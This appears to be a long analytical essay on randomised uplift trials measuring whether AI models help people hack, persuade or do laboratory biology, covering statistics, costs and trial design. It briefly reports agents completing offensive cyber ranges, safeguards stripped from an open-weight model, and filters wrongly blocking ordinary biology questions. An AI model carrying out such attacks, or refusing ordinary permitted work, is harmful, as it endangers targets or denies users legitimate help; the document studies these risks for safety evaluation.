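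The study was small, and more experienced users might have caught the false claims. Still, it shows that an expert doesn't automatically benefit from a model, because these participants were trained in biology and still missed errors about a part of it they didn't know.

Expert trials are difficult in practice because experts are hard to recruit and differ a great deal from one another. A researcher with three years of laboratory experience and one with twenty may both count as experts, and in a group of ten, one unusually able person can distort the average. A crossover trial avoids much of this distortion because each person works both with and without the model, as Zhang and colleagues' ten novices did, but with half the group starting in each condition.

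To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, a trial with separate groups needs about 126 people. A crossover trial, in which each person does one task with the model and one without, needs only about 20 if people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7. The tasks would have to be equally difficult, and people might carry over what the model taught them from one task to the next, but 20 experts is a realistic number to recruit.

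As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial comparing experts with and without AI. All of Anthropic's expert trials ended with a written document, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could not test in practice whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 evaluations would work. A crossover trial could begin with a harmless task that experienced biologists sometimes fail, and measure how often they succeed and how long they take.

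## 2024 to 2026: trials on cyberattack and persuasion

Hacking and persuasion are much quicker to study than laboratory work. An attempt to take control of a practice computer usually succeeds or fails within hours, and a few questions before and after a conversation can show whether it changed a person's mind. Participants can also do something close to the real act, because breaking into a practice computer harms nobody and asking strangers for charitable donations is an everyday activity.

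### Meta's 62 volunteers

In 2024, Meta tested whether Llama 3 405B, a model anyone can download, helped people hack. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the study of 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, which involves breaking into systems to find their weaknesses. The other half were novices who had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

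Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with a search engine and the model. The model had no safeguards, but participants had to copy text between the chatbot and their own screen, and nobody told them how much to use it. The challenge had four phases, from exploring the network to taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their claims against a record of what they typed.

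| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model | 22% more (39 instead of 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved per phase | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Felt they learned faster with the model | 22 of 31 | 17 of 31 |

No novice completed all four phases in either hour. The time savings cover only people who reached the same phases both times.

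Wan and colleagues report p-values for these differences but not error ranges, which can be roughly estimated. The 31 novices completed seven more phases in total with the model, or 0.23 each. If the change per novice had a standard deviation of one phase, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 phases fewer to 0.6 more. Novices averaged about one phase without the model, so its effect could range from a slight decrease in phases completed to an increase of more than half.

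The study also had no randomised control arm. Meta randomised which machine people attacked first, so a difference in difficulty would roughly cancel out, but everyone used the model in the second hour. Practice from the first hour could have inflated the model's apparent benefit, and tiredness or an overrunning meeting could have hidden a real one. Having half the participants start with the model would have balanced these effects at no extra cost.

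Most novices thought the model helped them learn faster, but participants' opinions of the model barely correlated with the time they saved. Self-reported uplift, which Anthropic collected from its Mythos 5 teams, may therefore be unreliable.

In the main text, Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" for both groups. In the appendix, they are more careful and say the study can't show whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or bias. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, describes the result as "insignificant uplift", which a reader could easily take to mean a trivial effect.

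Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) argued in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that Meta's safety evaluation of Llama 3 could not represent real-world risk because it ignored how easily people can remove a downloadable model's safeguards. Their example was Meta's testing of whether the model complied with harmful requests. The hacking study avoids this problem because its model had no safeguards to remove.

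But the hacking study has other weaknesses as a guide to real attacks. Both machines came from the easy end of Hack The Box, a site for practising hacking, and a criminal would have far more than an hour. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues also recommend strong elicitation, such as further training or giving the model tools, but Meta's participants had only a chat window. The result shows how Meta's employees did under those conditions in 2024, but it is very little evidence of what a determined attacker could have done with the same model.

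Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Teams of two worked for six hours with internet access, and some could also use the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no significant uplift and mentions a power analysis, but it doesn't give the number of teams, so readers can't tell how large an effect the study might have missed.

### RAND's 157 participants

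The UK AI Security Institute later commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part. They included novices and people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

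Participants had eight hours for challenges in network operations, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND arranged the challenges into three attack chains, each representing a complete operation. The main outcome was whether participants completed a chain, and RAND also looked at how far they got and how long they took.

Few of the differences in completion were statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

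An 18-point gain would matter if it were real. If half of the participants were novices and 30% of the novices without AI finished the easiest chain, the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about −3 to 39 points. By the sample-size formula for success rates, a trial would need about 120 novices per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting an 18-point gain with a one-sided 5% test, or about 150 per arm with a two-sided 5% test.

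Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI may help novices more than skilled people, as some other studies have found. The evidence for this is weak because, on similar assumptions, the 13-point gap between the two groups' gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points either way. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on the easiest chain.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences weren't significant either. They are also hard to interpret because AI may have changed who finished. If AI helped slower people complete a challenge they would otherwise have abandoned, the average would understate the time it saved.

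Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the models gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to carry on, rather than helping equally at every step. The 2025 laboratory trial showed a similar pattern: people with AI requested their materials sooner but rarely finished. If this holds outside a trial, AI could increase the number of people who attempt an attack before it makes many of them good at it.

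The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured help from chatbots with safeguards, and people with unrestricted models might have gained more.

Counting only completed attacks also loses information when almost everyone fails. A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift*, counted steps instead. "Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker who relies on programs written by others. Across 101 attempts by 38 novices, those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

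A second analysis compared the groups within each of the eight tasks and combined the results. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than one without it, but the interval of 46% to 72% included 50%, which would mean no effect. Partial progress is easier to detect than complete success, although an attacker who gets one step further may still achieve nothing.

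### Agents that need no novice

Four weeks after publishing the trial, RAND released a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), that made much of the trial out of date. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer by itself. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in mainly when a process got stuck.

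The two studies differ both in the age of the models and in who carried out the work. In the trial, people had to act on the chatbots' advice themselves, while Claude Code could act on its own advice and try again. Comparing the studies therefore can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of removing the person. At least some attempts also did not start from the beginning, because one agent used progress that another model had already made on a target.

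Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. That is plausible, but RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves. A short trial could test the claim by giving novices Claude Code and a practice target and counting how many succeed.

Uplift is a less useful measure once an agent can do the whole task by itself. If the agent succeeds nine times in ten, a novice who can start it will succeed about as often, so the trial mostly measures whether novices can install and start the agent. Researchers have therefore turned to measuring how long an expert would need for the same work. This shows how much skilled labour the agent replaces, but not who could use it or what they would do with it.

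Researchers often estimate expert times instead of measuring them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones for scoring. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the attack, but Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, attributes an estimate of 14 hours to AISI.

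How much this matters depends on how the estimate is used. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every six months, the gap between 14 and 20 hours would equal about three months of progress, and a fivefold error would equal 14 months. Comparing two models on the same range doesn't require knowing how long an expert would take.

Measuring the time wouldn't take an especially large effort. Ten experts working for 20 hours each would spend 200 hours on the range, while RAND's 157 participants had about 1,250 hours in total. Deciding how to count experts who fail or give up is harder, because an average based only on those who finish would make the task look quicker than it is for a typical expert.

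Models have started completing the range. In its first test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version had finished the range in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in three of ten.

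With only ten attempts each, the two versions of Mythos Preview are hard to tell apart. If they were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes about 18% of the time by chance. Researchers can fix this by running more attempts, since running an agent another 50 times is far easier than recruiting another 50 people.

Beating the range also doesn't mean that a model could attack a real company. Bowley points out that the model started inside the network and the range had no active security monitoring or defensive tools. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include human defenders, though they acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on how good the defenders are. Expert times would also have to change, since someone trying to avoid detection may need to work much more slowly.

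### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

Persuasion trials can have large samples, which all other trials in this field have lacked. In June 2026, researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities released *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four preregistered experiments.

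In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Unlike in an uplift trial, the human persuaders had no AI help, so their results are an expert baseline.

The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company and had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

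| Human persuaders | People | Conversations | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

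AI was more persuasive than every human group. The result depends little on the definition of the expert baseline, because no individual persuader's estimate exceeded the AI average. This evidence is stronger than that from most biology benchmarks, where the best experts often did much better than the average expert. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards their group's average, but a second analysis without this adjustment found no more persuaders who appeared to beat the AI average than chance would produce.

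To try to close the gap, the team then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In comparisons between groups within each experiment, the AI's lead fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. The debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

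When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

Because the sample was large, this null result rules out a lead of even 2 points for the slower AI. The null result in the 2025 laboratory trial, by contrast, was consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate. The larger sample also gave the researchers some evidence about why the AI was persuasive. The slower version made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and groups that made more claims generally changed more minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. But the limit changed both speed and length, so the experiment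 can't show which mattered more.

The study included thousands of conversations, so it measures its canvassers' effect precisely. It provides less evidence about canvassers in general because there were only 19, all from one company. The website also prevented people from pasting prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. This stopped them from secretly using chatbots but probably slowed the human persuaders, and speaking face to face might have suited them better.

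The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers were from the same company, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. The analysis included 1,528 people who talked to the AI, 1,019 who talked to a canvasser and 341 in the control group.

Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the ratio between about 2 and 12. The ratio compares the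 increases in giving, not the total amounts given.

A donation is better evidence than a stated opinion because it costs the person money, and earlier research had found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. But giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a small sacrifice. When the team offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, it found no remaining effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinions was still detectable after five to ten months, but it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

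### What biology can't copy

A persuasion study gets useful data from every short conversation because it can record a shift of a few points on a 100-point scale. At £12 an hour, 14 minutes of a respondent's time costs less than £3. The 2025 laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant, and most participants were recorded only as failures on its primary endpoint. A trial with 1,000 novices per arm could reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to just over 10%, but it would cost about $25 million at the same rate.

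Repeating the task is also harder in biology. Each debater in the first experiment held about 18 conversations, always with someone new to the discussion. Participants in a biology trial are no longer novices after eight weeks of learning laboratory techniques, so researchers have to recruit new ones for the next attempt.

The laboratory trial in biology also measured behaviour, but biologists can do this only on a harmless proxy. In the persuasion research, asking for a charitable donation used much the same skills as asking for money dishonestly, and the researchers could observe the whole exchange. A laboratory task that covered more of the steps towards a weapon would be more dangerous to run.

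## 2026: standards, costs and whether trials can keep pace with model releases

Until 2026, most teams running an uplift trial had to work out the method for themselves. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, in fields from biology to law. RAND published the findings in March 2026 as *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and a revised version followed in May. The practitioners' main difficulty was that a randomised trial needs a stable treatment and a clear alternative, while AI models, the internet and people's skill with chatbots all keep changing.

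The interviews are a better guide to independent research than to companies' own trials. The team approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked for an AI company. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers don't expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons.

### What goes wrong during a trial

A company can update a chatbot during a trial without telling its users, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a clinical trial. One practitioner planning a hacking study noticed that a model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches every participant at once, the comparison between the arms is still fair, but the result applies to a changing service rather than a particular model. If it reaches some participants first, members of the AI arm receive different treatments.

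The practitioners propose that developers keep a fixed version available until the study ends, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends keeping the version fixed. This requires the developer's cooperation unless the model is downloadable, in which case researchers can keep their own copy. Participants in a long trial may also finish with an outdated model. Researchers in the 2025 laboratory trial instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 as they came out, so its result reflects access to the best models of that summer.

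The baseline that models are compared against also changes over time. Before programmers had AI assistants, their editors completed lines of code, so even "no AI" can mean an older kind of automation. One practitioner warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which researchers keep updating the baseline and overlook the total change. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by 30% over the one before, no single trial looks alarming, but the rate with the fifth model is about 3.7 times the original. A series of trials therefore needs one fixed baseline, even if an internet without AI becomes harder to recreate each year.

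People in the control arm may also use AI secretly or pick up tips from friends in the other arm. Suppose a fifth of them use a chatbot and benefit as much as the AI arm does. The measured difference shrinks to 80% of its true size, and the trial needs about 56% more people, because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Practitioners suggested separate schedules for the two arms, restricted laptops, and an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to cheating without losing their pay or bonus. An amnesty helps researchers measure the leakage but doesn't undo its effect on the results, and dropping the people who confess may make the arms less alike.

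Users' skill is harder to account for. The practitioner from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another complained that people confuse how well users do with a model now and how well they would do after several more years of practice. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to know the second. Giving both arms a few hours of training beforehand narrows this gap only a little.

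Participants' expectations can also affect the result, because they know whether they are using a chatbot, whereas patients in a drug trial may not know whether their pill is real. Someone who expects the chatbot to be brilliant may work harder or check its answers less. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the trial is trying to measure, since people outside a trial have expectations too.

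Paskov and colleagues also collected ideas for making trials cheaper and easier to compare. The most useful is probably a library of tasks that several organisations build together, so that each new team doesn't spend months designing and piloting its own. The library would need to cover several routes to the same harm, because finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on another. Its owners would also have to keep the tasks private, or developers might train models on them, deliberately or not.

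Other suggestions suit misuse research less well. Companies often release a product to some customers before others, and researchers can compare the two groups as a natural experiment. That could work for studying office productivity, but researchers can't observe how many customers try to make a weapon. Another suggestion is to test a new task on AI agents instead of pilot participants. Agents might cheaply find a confusing instruction, but the important mistake in planning the laboratory trial was not expecting most novices to fail at cloning, and agents couldn't have predicted that.

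### Rules for running and reporting trials

McCaslin and colleagues consider a company's report detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise only if it meets all 28 criteria of their STREAM standard. Some criteria cover the company's decision as well as the test. Under these, a company should state how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, what results would have changed its conclusion, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant. These details would help readers judge whether the decision was careful or rushed.

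The 28 criteria apply to benchmarks. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only provisional advice, based on interviews with people who have run them. They advise teams to explain how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", which models and safeguards the AI arm had, what they did about cheating, and what the trial had enough statistical power to show. Several developers' trials, including Meta's, fall short of this advice.

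Where details could help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving them out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and printing a statement from that body. This is a sensible compromise, and developers would have little reason to object that it gives away dangerous information.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines covering a trial from the choice of participants to the sharing of data. It also provides a model sentence for reporting a result, which names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison, the period and the effect with its confidence interval. For the 2025 laboratory trial, the sentence would read roughly: "Among 153 people with little laboratory experience, access to mid-2025 models changed the share completing three core tasks by −1.4 percentage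 points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks." Reported with these details, the result is clearly not proof that chatbots are harmless.

The guidelines are for trials of all kinds, and following some of them would be dangerous in misuse research. One is to publish each participant's anonymised data and the study's prompts. Another, suggested for fairness, is to offer the AI to the control group afterwards. A team testing an unrestricted model on biological tasks should do neither, and would do better to use the arrangement that McCaslin and colleagues propose.

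The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines improves research. It also says that some teams will find them demanding, and that adopting only a few is difficult because they depend on one another. For example, a team can't usefully plan to compare novices with trained people without recruiting enough of both.

### The price of a stricter threshold

The most expensive guideline is the one that sets the significance threshold for new claims at 0.5% instead of 5%. With a two-sided test, z_α rises from 1.96 to 2.81. The required sample is proportional to (z_α + z_β)², so at 80% power it grows by a factor of

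(2.81 + 0.84)² ÷ (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 1.70

and at 90% power by a factor of about 1.59. The stricter threshold therefore takes roughly 60 to 70% more participants.

The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better information is available. The table shows the total number of participants a two-arm trial needs for 80% power to detect those effects, or to detect a doubling of the success rate that novices achieved without AI in the 2025 laboratory trial.

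| Effect to detect | 5% threshold | 0.5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 standard deviations | about 200 | about 330 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | about 350 | about 590 |
| Success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% | about 640 | about 1,080 |

The guidelines' rule of thumb is that testing whether the AI helps one group more than another takes four times as many people again. At the laboratory trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, the extra 440 people in the last row would cost around $5.5 million.

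If a team can't afford to recruit more participants, a stricter significance threshold lowers its trial's statistical power. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% threshold has a 50% chance at 0.5%.

The choice of threshold matters for results such as the finding that novice hackers got 0.88 steps further with AI-written code. The confidence interval for that figure implies a p-value of roughly 0.03. The choice would make no difference to the large gain in the on-screen biology trial, which easily passes both thresholds, or to the laboratory trial's main result, which passes neither.

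The guidelines tell researchers to describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong instead of passing or failing it. They also allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A trial that repeats an old design with a new model is not quite a direct replication, because the treatment has changed, but there is a good case for treating it as one.

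The same money could instead fund a 1,080-person trial that keeps the 5% threshold. That trial would have about a 95% chance of detecting the doubling, up from 80% with 640 people. Missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm in a release decision, so the extra power is usually the better use of the money.

### Money, staff and laboratory space

The 153-person trial cost $1.9 million. Luca Righetti, who helped run it, compares this in his METR post with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He concludes that cost is less of a barrier than people assume, and that the main constraint is a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who are good at running operations. The trial took four dedicated staff more than a year. Before the first session, they had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit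 the participants.

The cost comparison favours trials more than it should, because researchers can run an existing benchmark on each new model for very little, while every trial needs new participants. Righetti replies that benchmarks lose much of their value for ruling out danger once models beat the experts, which often happens within months. But SecureBio was still using the virology test to compare new models in November 2026, more than a year and a half after its publication.

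His claim about staff is more convincing, although he has an interest in making it, since his post also encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. The interviews support the claim. Ten of the 16 practitioners had worked on only one uplift study, and when Paskov and colleagues asked for further names, people often suggested someone already on the list. The shortage may ease faster than this suggests, because many people in medicine, psychology and economics already know how to run a large trial, though they would need to work with biologists and AI specialists.

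Cost does not prevent the largest companies from running trials. Anthropic had operating expenses of more than $12 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Two trials a year at the 2025 price would cost $3.8 million, or about 0.03% of those expenses.

But the 2025 trial was too small to settle the question. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, using a one-sided 5% test, would need about 700 participants and cost $8.7 million at the same average cost per participant. The true figure would be lower, since some costs, such as designing the tasks, don't grow with the number of participants, but it would still be a large sum for a nonprofit. The team would also need four or five times the laboratory space, or about nine months of back-to-back sessions in the same laboratory. Righetti is right about a trial of the size he ran,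 but for one this large, laboratory space and money could be as scarce as staff.

### Where the time goes

The laboratory trial held its last session on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. In that time, six models set new records on the Capabilities Index, a single measure that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark scores. Righetti counted another four leading models released while the trial was running.

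| Phase | Time taken in the 2025 trial | Scope for saving time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, piloting, approval and recruitment | At least four months | Large, if a team repeats the design |
| Laboratory sessions | Eight weeks | Very small |
| Analysis, writing and publication | 180 days | Large |

The planning time is an estimate. If the team's work lasted one year and ended at publication, subtracting the other two phases leaves just over four months for planning. The team worked for more than a year, so planning may have taken longer.

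A team that repeats a trial can reuse its tasks, equipment and training course, and much of its ethics application. Recruitment will still take time because each trial needs new novices. Righetti thinks teams can shorten the whole process without losing rigour, but he expects new work each time, such as teaching participants to use the latest models well.

The sessions are the hardest part to shorten. Cells take days to grow, and few people finished the core tasks even in eight weeks. A four-week trial would have fewer successes and so would need more people. Testing only the planning stage on a computer would be much quicker, but it can't measure how well people do the physical lab work. RAND's hacking trial, by comparison, took each participant eight hours.

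Faster analysis would save the most time. The laboratory trial's main result compares two success rates, based mostly on instrument readings, so a statistician with prepared code could calculate it within a day once the last samples are in. Checking the data, interpreting the secondary results and reading the participants' conversations with the models take far longer. The study that traced many cloning failures to bad advice from the models appeared about 15 months after the last session.

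A team could therefore give the main result to governments and developers within a few weeks and publish the rest later. People might then act on an early figure before anyone has found the errors in it. Registering the analysis beforehand and having a second statistician repeat it would reduce that risk without adding much time.

Even a very efficient trial would be too slow for the usual release schedule. Righetti writes that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and planning the release. A trial with eight weeks of sessions and two weeks of analysis takes ten weeks, even if the participants and the laboratory are ready on the first day. A company that wants a laboratory result for its new model before release has to delay the release.

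### Testing the proposals for a regular series

Righetti proposes running trials on their own schedule instead of fitting one into each release. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every model, and trials, perhaps twice a year at first, would check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do. If a trial revealed a problem, the companies would tighten their safeguards.

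How well this works depends on the delay between choosing the models and reporting the result. At the pace of 2025, the newest result would cover models chosen nearly eight months earlier, and that gap would grow to almost 14 months just before the next result arrived. If the team cut the analysis to six weeks, every result in the series would be more current, and the range would be about three to nine months.

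The trials would also have to be precise enough to check a benchmark against. If two trials were each as imprecise as the one in 2025, their risk ratios could differ by a factor of up to about five by chance alone, which could easily hide a real improvement in the models. The series would need larger trials or more common outcomes, such as success at cell culture. Putting novices' old questions to new models could help between trials, but it tests the models' advice and not what people do with it.

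Righetti also mentions continuous enrolment, in which new participants keep joining and use whichever models are current. A team would be ready when an important model appeared and wouldn't have to recruit and train staff again for each trial. But at the 2025 laboratory's capacity, a model would have to stay in the trial for more than eight months before enough people had used it to detect a doubling of the success rate, and most models would be out of date by then.

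Researchers running a continuous trial might still be able to measure whether success rises with each generation of models, without reaching a separate verdict on each one. They would have to keep recruiting for the control arm, because internet search and the participants would change over the years. They would also need stricter rules for checking the data as they come in, because five equally spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

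Testing several models together reduces the number of participants needed only if the models share an arm or a control group. In the 2025 trial, participants could switch between models from three companies, which costs little extra and shows what a novice can do with access to several models. This design can't show which model helped, and access to several may help more than access to any one of them, because people can use one model to check another's answers. It is therefore unsuitable when a company needs evidence about its own product.

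One compromise is to test each model in its own arm of a single trial, with a shared control group. At the size discussed above, testing two models this way would take 1,050 people, a quarter fewer than the roughly 1,400 needed for two separate trials. But the trial would still be too small to rank similar models reliably. If 10% of novices completed the tasks with one model and 13% with another, detecting the difference would take about 1,900 people per arm.

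Pooled funding suits these trials because every company would learn something from them. Righetti suggests that AI companies contribute funding or that government institutes run the trials. Without an agreement, each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. An agreement can also cause problems if the funders choose the task or can block publication. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that researchers can secure the right to publish by contract, but a small team that depends on a developer for money and model access may not be able to insist on it. Government funding would avoid some of this pressure, although researchers would still need developers' help to test unreleased models.

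The last proposal is to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Righetti points out that the filters companies now use against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after a worrying result would have to either withdraw the model or keep selling it without filters until they were ready.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 supports his view. According to the Hindustan Times, the model's filters at first blocked many ordinary biology questions, and an update in August 2026 cut these false blocks by about 85%. The company needed real use to find and fix the problem, so an early start was worthwhile, although students and scientists had to put up with the faulty filters in the meantime. The fall in false blocks doesn't show whether the filters still catch dangerous questions as well as before,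 which a company would have to test separately.

Even with early safeguards in place, trials are still needed to help decide how strict those safeguards should be. Most trials have little statistical power, so a company that has built filters but waits for a conclusive result before using them could wait a long time. It should decide in advance what result, or what degree of uncertainty, will make it turn them on.

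### Models that nobody can recall

Righetti's plan depends on the company being able to reverse a release. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can add filters or withdraw access when a trial reveals a danger. He accepts that the plan fails if the company can't undo the release, if too much could go wrong between trials, or if the next trial is too far off. Even when the company runs the model itself, it can't take back advice the model has already given.

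The plan fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a trial finds a danger six months after release, its results can still inform governments, but people will already have copies of the model. Building filters early doesn't help much either, because people who run the model on their own computers can leave them out. Safeguards built into the model can also be removed, as researchers did with Llama-2 for about $200. Continuous enrolment and pooled funding would make trials more efficient but would not solve these problems.

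The evidence has to come before the release. The most direct way to ensure this is for the developer to wait for a trial, which would delay the release by at least ten weeks and probably several months. The trial should use strong elicitation and a model without safeguards. Even then, a result from the first few weeks is likely to understate what people will eventually do with the model.

A less costly option is for developers of open-weight models to use results from trials of closed models. If open-weight models reach a given level of ability later than closed ones, a trial of the closed models could produce a result before comparable open ones arrive. The gap would have to be longer than the trial, which takes nearly eight months at the pace of 2025, or about three with faster analysis. The developer would then have to use benchmarks to show that its model was no more capable than the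 ones in the trial. It should leave a wide margin, because a mistaken release could not be undone.

This is a reasonable way to clear models that are well below the level of concern. It doesn't work for an open-weight model that matches or outperforms the closed ones, since there is no earlier trial to learn from. A developer that releases such a model without running its own trial is accepting an unmeasured risk on everyone else's behalf.

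### New capacity in Britain

On 24 October 2026, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with government agencies, universities and AI companies, according to its launch text, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab is part of a £165 million programme, with the other £65 million going to disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

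The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The launch text doesn't mention uplift trials, but the lab could run them later, since they would fit its broader mission of helping Britain understand biological threats and it will employ both biologists and AI specialists. However, the companies are mostly contributing credits for using their models, and these credits can't pay for the participants, laboratory staff and benches that trials lack. If the lab did test its supporters' models, it should disclose their contributions in the results, as the 33 guidelines recommend.

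The AI Security Institute is a more likely source of new trials. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the institute will receive an extra £120 million in the same package and already tests the most powerful models before release. It has also studied novices in the laboratory and commissioned RAND's 157-person hacking trial. At the exchange rate CNA gives, £120 million is about $160 million, enough for more than 80 trials at the price of the 2025 trial. The government hasn't said how much of the money, if any, will go to uplift trials, and the institute has many other risks to study.
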